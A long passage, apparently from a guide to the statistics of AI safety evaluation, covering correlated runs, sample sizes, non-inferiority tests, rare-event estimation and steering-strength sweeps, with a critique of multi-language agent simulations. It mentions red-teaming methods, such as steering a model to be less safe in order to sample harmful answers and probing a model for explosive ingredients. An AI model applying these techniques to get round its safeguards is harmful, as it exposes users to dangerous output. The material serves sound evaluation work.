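Independent runs would give *v*/*m*, so correlation multiplies the variance by the part in brackets, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs, *n*, by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits this formula to a 1965 work by Kish and applies it to a panel of nine judge models. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

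| Correlation between runs | 100 runs are worth | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cases | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 53 cases | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 18 cases | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 cases | 26% | 26% |

The last two columns differ because the effective sample size is based on variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls the substitution a heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own harm rate, drawn from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. That model also assumes a pattern in how harm rates vary across prompts. If a safeguard causes harm on a little over half the runs of some prompts and never affects the others, the correlation is again 0.5, but the bound is 15%. No pattern gives a bound above 26%,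 because a prompt can't be more likely to get through ten runs without harm than through one.

Measured correlations tend to be high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would have added little, because the effective number of ratings for one item cannot exceed 1/*r*. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs on a programming benchmark. These figures concern ratings and correct code rather than harm events, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.5 isn't a pessimistic guess.

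A tester can't estimate *r* from a test with no harm events, because the estimate compares the variation between prompts with the total variation, and both are zero. Very different safeguards could produce the same clean record. A safeguard that spoils 1% of the runs of every prompt has a 37% chance of causing no harm in all 100 runs, and one that spoils every run of one prompt in ten has a 35% chance. The tester could borrow a correlation from an earlier version of the safeguard that caused some harm, if the new version seems likely to fail in a similar way. Otherwise the safe choice is to count prompts instead of runs and report 26%.

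Different prompts can be correlated too. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. If the company in the opening example wrote its 200 prompts as ten variations on each of 20 templates, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template would make them equivalent to about 105 independent prompts and raise the bound from 1.5% to 2.8%. The problem is more extreme when people probe a model by hand. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed.

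Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the share of harmful responses better reflects what users receive. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

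### What clustered and hierarchical models add

When a test has found some harm, the simplest way to correct for correlation is a clustered standard error. The tester calculates a harm rate for each prompt and bases the error bars on how much those rates vary between prompts, so nobody has to guess *r*. If the test found no harm, every prompt has a rate of zero and the error bars have zero width, as they do with the normal approximation.

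Hierarchical models describe the structure of the test in more detail. A model for prompts grouped by topic might be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+a_{\text{topic}}+b_{\text{prompt}}$$

where *p* is the chance of harm in one run, *μ* sets the overall level, and *a* and *b* are adjustments for the topic and the prompt. The software estimates how large the adjustments typically are, as well as the adjustments themselves. A topic with few prompts gets an estimate close to the overall level, while one with plenty of data keeps an estimate close to its own results. This is called partial pooling.

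*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, including to tests with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two scores. For a deployed product, the overall rate should instead reflect how often users ask each kind of question.

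Luettgau and colleagues also argue that ordinary error bars are too narrow and encourage overconfidence. Their example doesn't show this, because they compare ordinary error bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score is about 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. Their method should have a greater advantage when a test has many small groups or repeated runs.

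A Bayesian hierarchical model gives a bound on the harm rate even when there are no harm events, but the bound depends heavily on the prior. The priors in the HiBayES examples suit benchmark scores and put the overall rate between roughly 10% and 90% with 95% probability. A tester who reused them for a rare harm would start almost certain that the harm rate was above 1%. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before running the analysis, which would catch this mistake.

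A tester also has to decide which prompts the claim is about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. In tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

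The 3% bound from 10 prompts with 10 runs each is correct for benchmark harm. If runs of the same prompt differ only by chance, the average harm rate on those ten prompts is below 3% at the usual confidence level, even if some prompts are riskier than others. The bound for all prompts of the same kind could be as high as 26%, so a company that publishes the 3% figure should say that it covers only those ten prompts, which few customers will ever send.

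Keller and colleagues used hierarchical models to separate the same two sources of noise as Wang, the choice of questions and the repeated runs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about whether arguments are logically valid, results varied more from run to run. Extra questions would therefore be more useful for the table problems, and extra runs for the logic problems.

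The same reasoning applies to judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that agreement between a judge's repeated ratings shows only that the ratings are repeatable with the same model and instructions.

### Tuning, stopping and picking the best result

Companies usually test a safeguard more than once. Suppose the first version of a steering method spoils the answers to 3 of 200 prompts. The engineers adjust the detector to ignore those three, run the same 200 prompts again and find no harm. If the adjustment fixed only those prompts, the first run is still the best evidence about all other prompts, and its upper bound on the harm rate was 3.8%. The second run confirms that the repair worked on the three known cases, but it doesn't support the 1.5% bound that zero harms in 200 prompts would normally give.

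Choosing among several settings causes a similar problem, even if nobody looks at individual prompts. A setting with a true harm rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of a clean result on 200 prompts. If a company tries ten such settings, each on its own prompts, the chance that at least one comes out clean is about 40%. If every setting gets the same prompts, the chance is usually lower, because the settings tend to fail on the same ones, but it can still be well above 5%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the ten settings, as for ten kinds of harm in one test, gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the harm rate of whichever clean setting the company reports.

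A fresh test is usually better than a correction. The company can use one set of prompts to choose the setting and a second set, which the engineers have never seen, to test it. If the second test is clean, the ordinary bound applies again. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a similar programme for whole models in July 2026, which tests them on data their developers can't see. Hidden data offers less protection if a developer submits many versions and publishes only the best score.

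A tester who plans 300 prompts but stops after 100 clean ones can still use the 3% bound for 100 cases. But extending a test because the result was disappointing makes a safeguard more likely to pass when it shouldn't. Suppose a company wants to show that its harm rate is below 1.5%, which takes 199 clean prompts. If it finds one harm event, it continues to 315 prompts, where one event would be acceptable. If it finds a second, it continues to 418, where two would be. Although each limit is correct for a test whose size was fixed in advance, a safeguard with a true harm rate of exactly 1.5% would pass at one of the three points about 9% of the time, instead of the 5% for a single fixed test. Further extensions would raise its chances again.

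Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance. For an internal test, a dated file that the engineers can't edit would serve much of the same purpose. It should list every setting the company tried, including those it dropped, because outsiders can't correct for attempts they don't know about.

### Prompts that differ from real use

A clean test puts no limit on harm among prompts unlike the ones tested, unless something links the two. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That is partly deliberate, since their authors wanted to imitate attackers, and real attacks may be closer to the benchmarks than ordinary queries are. But a company can't use such prompts to show that a safeguard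 leaves ordinary users unharmed. (Steering can also change later prompts in a conversation, because users respond to what the model wrote.)

Language is an obvious gap, as most published safety research covers only English. If 190 of the company's 200 prompts were in English and 10 in Japanese, the test could show only that the safeguard spoils no more than 26% of Japanese answers. If 30% of its customers write in Japanese, the safeguard could be spoiling nearly 8% of all answers.

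Testing each group of users separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a safeguard has no effect in any of 16 languages, and the tester checks each language at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will show a significant effect is 56%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each language's p-value must be below about 0.3%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th smallest with 5% × *k*/16, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this method to a list of main tests and labelled the remaining analyses exploratory.

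A tester who claims that an effect differs between languages should also test the difference directly. A significant benefit in English and a non-significant one in Japanese may mean only that the Japanese sample was smaller. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme results towards the average, and Luettgau and colleagues say this makes a separate correction unnecessary. But it can also understate real harm to a small group. When one group looks worse, the most convincing check is a new test on that group alone.

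### Fukui's simulations in 16 languages

Fukui claims, based on 1,584 simulations, that safety instructions help simulated groups in English but can make them worse in other languages. Each simulation put ten agents with different personalities in a fictional residential facility for 15 turns, where an authority pressed them into sexual disclosures, coerced intimacy, punishments and finally the expulsion of a member into freezing weather. Some agents had safety instructions, always in English and about 200 tokens long, that told them to refuse harmful demands. Fukui counted each simulation as one case instead of counting its roughly 150 statements separately, which is sensible because the agents responded to one another.

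| Study | Simulations | Languages | What varied | Registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | English, Japanese | Share of agents with safety instructions | No |
| 2 | 1,174 | 16 | Share of agents with safety instructions | Second stage only |
| 3 | 180 | English, Japanese | An extra instruction to address people by name | Yes |
| 4 | 80 | English, Japanese | Two other models, with and without safety instructions | Yes |

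The main outcome was an index of "collective pathology":

$$\text{index}=z(\text{monologue})+z(\text{sexual content})-z(\text{protective speech})$$

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below an average. Software used brackets and asterisks to identify monologue, meaning an agent's private thoughts, and lists of keywords to identify protective speech and sexual content. A second index, for "dissociation", added monologue and protective speech and subtracted sexual content.

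In the first study, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the pathology index in English fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instructions to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. The Japanese rise was 0.77 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.92 and a p-value of 0.038. Fukui had not predicted it, and the four hypotheses from a pilot study all failed. An unplanned result this close to the 5% threshold justifies another study but is weak evidence by itself. The English effect was more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

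The second study extended the comparison to 16 languages. With all ten agents instructed, the index rose in Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese and Korean. It fell in English, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by the direction of this change and then reported that the groups did not overlap. Groups sorted this way cannot overlap, even if the changes are random.

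Data from the study's second stage, with three, five or seven agents instructed, allow a fairer check. When the number of instructed agents rose from three to seven, the index moved in the expected direction in 12 of the 16 languages. Twelve or more matches would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the languages probably differ somewhat. The evidence for a real reversal is weaker, because Fukui's regression showed a clear fall in the second group of languages but no statistically significant rise in the first, even though Fukui had selected the first group because the index rose in those languages.

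The size of the reversal is also uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. For Dutch, the paper reports a rise of 1.87, the largest of any language, but the averages in the same table rise by only 0.19. Across the eight languages where the index rose, the mean reported rise is 0.85, but the mean rise calculated from the table is 0.19. The reported and calculated changes have the same direction in each of the 16 languages.

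The components of the index further weaken the claim of harm. In the eight languages where the index rose, instructed groups used less sexual content on average and slightly more protective speech, as the instructions intended. The index rose because the agents wrote more private monologue. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, interprets this monologue as withdrawal from the group, by analogy with patients in group therapy, but it could as easily be a model reasoning about a conflict between its instructions and the scene. The separate dissociation index rose in 15 of 16 languages, but more protective speech and less sexual content both raise it, so the instructions would appear to cause dissociation even if they had only their intended effects.

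In the third study, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling agents to address individuals by name. The pathology index in Japanese was higher with this addition than with the safety instructions alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The Japanese reversal did not appear in the fourth study's two models, but this isn't strong evidence against it, because the safety instructions did not reliably increase protective speech in those models and may have had little effect on them.

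Fukui acknowledges that the results may instead be due to a language mismatch, since the safety instructions were in English even when the agents spoke Japanese. No condition translated the instructions into Japanese while keeping everything else the same.

The simulations give a company good reason to check its safeguards in every language it serves, since a benefit in English may be smaller or absent in other languages. They are much weaker evidence that safety instructions harm people who use a chatbot in Japanese. The simulated agents were under extreme pressure from a scripted authority and influenced one another for 15 turns, unlike a chatbot answering one user. To measure harm to users, a tester could give a chatbot ordinary Japanese prompts with no safety instructions, with English instructions, and with a Japanese translation of those instructions, then have Japanese speakers compare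 the answers.

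## Choose a sample size that could reveal rare harm

Before the run, a tester can start from the highest acceptable harm rate and calculate how many prompts are needed for a result with no harms to be good evidence that the true rate is lower.

### From a tolerable rate to a number of prompts

The formula behind the rule of three also gives the number of independent prompts, *n*, that must all come through unharmed to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below *p*:

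$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Highest tolerable harm rate | Prompts, if none may show harm | Prompts, if one may show harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A judge that catches only 60% of harms raises the 299 to about 500, and correlated prompts raise it further.

These are minimums, and a safeguard well within the limit can easily fail such a small test. If it causes a harm event on 0.5% of prompts, it has only a 22% chance of passing a 299-prompt test that permits no harm events. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 harm events permitted, its chance of passing rises to 79%, while a safeguard at the 1% limit would pass about 4% of the time. The tester has to set the permitted number of harm events before the run.

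### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur approaches the same problem by asking how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. Suppose the harm rate is either an unacceptable *p*ᵤ or an acceptable *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. The next table uses Kaur's example of 520 prompts, which is the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. It assumes both rates were equally likely before the test.

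| Possible harm rates | Chance of the higher rate after no harms | Chance of the higher rate after one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence when harm is common but almost worthless when it is rare. Kaur calculates that when a tester uses 520 prompts to compare two possible harm rates, a clean result and a single harm carry equal weight if the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, the single harm is stronger evidence. Kaur answers people who dismiss safety benchmarks by pointing out that the clean result is stronger above it. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because above about 0.27% a single harm also favours the lower rate. At a 1% harm rate, a tester would expect about five harms in 520 prompts, so finding just one is reassuring.

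The formula also gives a sample size. If *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and the tester wants a clean result to multiply the odds by *τ* or less, then

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

When the lower rate is half the higher one, cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 prompts if that rate is 1% and 4,602 if it is 0.1%. Kaur bases *τ* on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should ask for a hundredfold cut in the odds, which takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%. With *r* = 0 and *τ* = 0.05, the formula becomes 3/*p* again.

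Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, even halving the odds would take about 139,000 prompts, so a company worried about harms that rare needs another kind of evidence.

These results assume a fixed scoring rule and independent prompts that resemble real use. They also depend on which two harm rates the tester compares. If the tester compares 0.1% with zero instead of 0.05%, the formula gives half as many prompts. Clean results can't settle whether a steering method can do harm, but a single prompt can if the model repeatedly answers it badly with steering and well without it. This holds whatever the overall harm rate.

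### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. At that lower rate, a model would give no harmful answers on all of AdvBench 59% of the time, and on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

The suites do worse at showing that one model is safer than another. If the two models' true rates were 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference would range from 15% with XSTest's 250 prompts to 59% with SafetyBench's 2,100. This chance is called the test's power. Testers usually aim for 80%, which here would take about 3,680 prompts per model.

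The audit covers the suites' size but not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and put very different tests on one scale. For example, XSTest measures needless refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Why comparing arms needs more data

Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 prompts, but telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,680 in each arm. With 299 per arm, the tester would expect about three bad answers in one arm and one or two in the other, and chance alone often produces a gap that small. With 3,680, the expected counts are 37 and 18. For two separate groups of prompts, the number needed in each arm is

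$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of bad answers without and with the intervention. The values *z*_α and *z*_β come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 and 0.842 for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The difference appears squared in the denominator, so detecting half the difference takes roughly four times as many prompts.

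*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a comparison that is too small. The researchers added text before the system prompts of four models, describing the user's current state, such as how focused the user was, and giving a policy for adapting the answer to it. This is an inference-time intervention, though not a safety method. Human raters checked whether answers fell below a safety floor. In one scenario, a user suddenly feels weak on one side of the body, and an answer fails if it suggests waiting until tomorrow.

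Six of 72 cases failed with the state and policy, compared with 1 of 72 without them, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to +15.7, p = 0.116). Arroyo Gallego and colleagues treat this result as a reason for further study and claim neither that the policy caused harm nor that it was safe.

A company with the same data could truthfully write that it found no significant increase in safety failures, even though the data are compatible with about one extra failure in every six or seven cases. Many readers would take the company's statement to mean "no harm". The study had no power calculation. If the true rates were the observed 8.3% and 1.4%, a two-sided test would need about 147 cases per arm for 80% power. Detecting a rise from 1.4% to 2.8% would take about 1,650 cases per arm.

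### Non-inferiority tests

A company that wants to claim its safeguard does no meaningful harm should use a non-inferiority test. An ordinary significance test assumes that the arms are equal, so a small, noisy test helps the company. A non-inferiority test assumes that the intervention is worse by at least a set margin, and the company has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice and requires testers to fix it before they see the data. The intervention passes if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the increase in bad answers is below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the intervention in *PresenceBench* would fail, because its upper limit is 15.7.

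Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 2% of prompts, and its maker will accept an increase of up to 1 point. If the safeguard in fact changes nothing, the number of cases needed per arm for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times0.02\times0.98}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}400$$

where *δ* is the margin. The tester would expect about 48 bad answers in each arm. If the unguarded arm had exactly 48, the safeguard would pass with up to 55.

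| Plan | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| One-sided 5% test, 1-point margin | about 2,400 |
| One-sided 2.5% test, 1-point margin | about 3,080 |
| One-sided 5% test, half-point margin | about 9,700 |
| One-sided 5% test, 1-point margin, weak judge | about 11,200 |

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses the stricter 2.5% level. The weak judge in the last row catches 60% of bad answers and rejects 2% of good ones. Its errors make the arms look more alike, so a true increase of 1 point appears as only 0.58 points. A tester who kept the 1-point margin would make it easier for a harmful safeguard to pass.

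Pairing, or testing both arms on the same prompts, can reduce these sample sizes. If their results differ on 2% of the prompts, about 1,240 prompts are enough for the first plan. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the test for two models evaluated on the same clustered data.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial used a margin of 8 points and passed, with an observed difference of 0.1 points and an upper limit of 3.9. An 8-point margin would be far too wide for a chatbot with a 2% failure rate, because it would allow five times as many bad answers. Even the 1-point margin would allow 50% more. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) offers a more useful precedent, a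 3-point margin on 542 programming tasks. That margin was smaller than the smallest improvement from moving up to a larger model (5.2 points).

Like McNemar's test, a non-inferiority test covers only the net change, so the tester still has to report harm events separately.

### Test where harm is likely

The easiest way to learn more from each run is to choose prompts that the intervention is likely to affect. In the opening example, the steering acted on 6% of prompts, so the tester could collect 299 prompts that trigger it and run only those. If none of the answers were spoiled, the test would show that the steering spoils less than 1% of steered answers, or 0.06% of all answers. The tester would need about 5,000 randomly chosen prompts to show the same thing. The 299 prompts have to be a fair sample of the real requests that trigger the steering, and the 6% has to be measured on real traffic.

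Choosing which prompts to test depends more on judgment. A tester might concentrate on prompts about drug doses, prompts in rare languages or prompts that nearly trigger a classifier. A high harm rate on these prompts doesn't measure how often ordinary users are harmed.

Kaur shows how to weigh a targeted search that finds no harm. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts actively look for failures, would find one in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If a campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Lowering the odds as much with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 harmless responses, if unsafe systems caused harm on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. Finding nothing would be much less informative if the campaign found failures in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. These percentages are hypothetical. To estimate the real ones for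 a steering method, a tester could run the campaign on a version known to spoil answers and on one known to be harmless.

### Importance sampling

Researchers have also developed ways to estimate rare events from fewer answers. Most of these methods target harmful outputs in general, so a tester needs a comparator to attribute the result to an intervention. With several of them, the tester can select prompts that the bare model almost always answers well and estimate how often the model answers them badly with the intervention. Nearly all of that rate is then due to the intervention, but the selection leaves out prompts that the bare model answers less reliably.

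Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used activation steering to make a model less safe. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, where harm is common, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) and *q*(*x*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models assign to answer *x*ᵢ, and *h* is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10 of 100 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000.

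The researchers first showed that testing a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely token. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from this direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts on harmless questions, behaviors that are closer to the side effects of a safeguard.

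For Phi-4, another of the models, one harmless-looking paraphrase of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore not apply to the same request worded differently.

Importance sampling fails when the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. Most runs then miss that harm, and the occasional run that finds it gives it a huge weight. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. For requests about illegal goods, the method estimated a harm rate of 0.57%, while direct sampling with about ten times as many answers gave 0.25%. On a small story-writing model that produced toxic stories about once in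 80,000, the method estimated a rate of zero in 11% of runs. In another test, they widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, and the method estimated less than half the true rate. A company that revises its harm rule should therefore collect new samples.

Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses a batch of unfinished answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to do so and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. This produced an estimate of 0.31% for illegal goods, and the samples remained usable under the wider definition. But individual estimates were still rough, and those for the 1-in-80,000 event typically varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

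Other methods can estimate the probability of much rarer events, though so far mainly in small models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, and tested events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depends on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse. For a claim that a safeguard is harmless, underestimating is probably worse, so an estimator that tends to overestimate may be preferable.

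To measure harm from steering, the tester needs the difference between the steered and unsteered models. One set of samples can serve for both:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_1(x_i)-p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the answer with and without steering. The sampling model must cover the bad answers of both. It should also favour the harms under study, so a model steered towards compliance would be a poor choice for finding needless refusals or wrong doses. The tester needs access to the model's internals, which usually limits the method to developers and open models.

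### Extrapolate from the worst prompts

A company that has tested only 1,000 prompts may want to know how likely the riskiest of 100,000 is to produce an unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest score tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to predict the highest score in the larger set.

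Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried for this kind of misuse, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same content.

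With only ten points, a different test set can give a different line. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers may change their prompts when earlier ones fail.

For a steering method, it is natural to extrapolate the increase in each prompt's chance of a bad answer, but this increase is negative for prompts that steering improves, and the score isn't defined for negative numbers. Forecasting separately with and without steering doesn't solve this, because the worst prompt with steering may not be the worst without it. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only prompts that the unsteered model answers reliably, as long as they limit the forecast to prompts of that kind.

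### Bounds that hold with certainty

A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token, and the model gives the probability of every branch. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a search through this tree for harmful text. The search adds the probability of each harmful branch it finds to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the search has covered little of the tree.

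In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same number of generated tokens, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 1 in 2.4 million. This shows that harm is possible but not that it is rare, since the upper limit is still 5.2%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so even a refusal that mentioned one would have counted.

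*BEAVER* (2025) describes a search that also gives an upper bound. It explores the most probable unfinished text first, and the gap between the two bounds narrows as it classifies more of the possible answers. For long answers, the gap can stay wide for a very long time. If the most likely token has a 90% probability at each of 100 steps, the most likely answer has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, and the search would have to classify a vast number of others.

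A tester would need a lower bound on bad answers with steering that exceeds the upper bound without it to prove that steering made a prompt's answers worse. The tree search assumes that harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. That is reasonable for weapon instructions, but a chatbot can correct a wrong dose two sentences later or add a missing emergency number at the end. For harms that later text can fix, the tester has to run the search to the end of each answer before judging it. The search is therefore most practical for a product with very short answers, such as one that sorts patients into four levels of urgency.

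## Measure what else steering and decoding methods change

Steering and contrastive decoding have a strength setting, and side effects usually grow as the developer turns it up. A test at a single strength may show no harm only because the strength was too low to have much effect, or a lot of harm because it was higher than necessary. Testers can tell these cases apart by measuring both the intended effect and the side effects at several strengths.

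### Sweep the strength

Hu and colleagues ran their pilot study of contrastive decoding on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at five strengths from 0 to 1. Full strength nearly halved the share of harmful responses but made the answers that had needed no intervention much worse. The quality score is the model's win rate against answers from GPT-4o, which also judged the comparisons. GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing could have lowered every score, but it is unlikely to explain why scores fell so sharply as the strength rose.

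The next table shows a sweep for the version in which a monitor deletes a flagged passage and turns on contrastive decoding while the model rewrites it. The quality scores in this table cover all prompts.

| Strength | Harmful responses | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 56.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 54.5 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 49.6 |

Someone who tested only a strength of 0.5 would find almost no loss of quality, but also very little benefit from the decoding. Between 0.5 and 1, the harmful share halves and quality falls by eight points. Strength 0 is a control in which the model writes the deleted passage again with its decoding unchanged. This alone lowered the harmful share from 12.28% with no intervention to 10.06%, so more than a quarter of the total reduction came from regenerating the passage.

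A comparison of two methods should use settings at which they have the same intended effect. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model write a short criticism of its flagged text and continue from there. This left 4.53% of responses harmful, with a quality score of 56.0. Contrastive decoding at full strength left nearly the same share harmful, 4.57%, but its quality score was only 49.6. At a strength of 0.5, contrastive decoding scored higher on quality than self-criticism but left twice as many responses harmful.

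A graph makes such comparisons easier. The tester puts the intended effect on the horizontal axis and one side effect on the vertical axis, then draws a curve for each method through its results at different strengths. The strength settings can't be compared between methods, because a setting of 1 may have a weak effect in one method and a strong one in another.

### Add a random direction and a plain prompt

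Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it processes text:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

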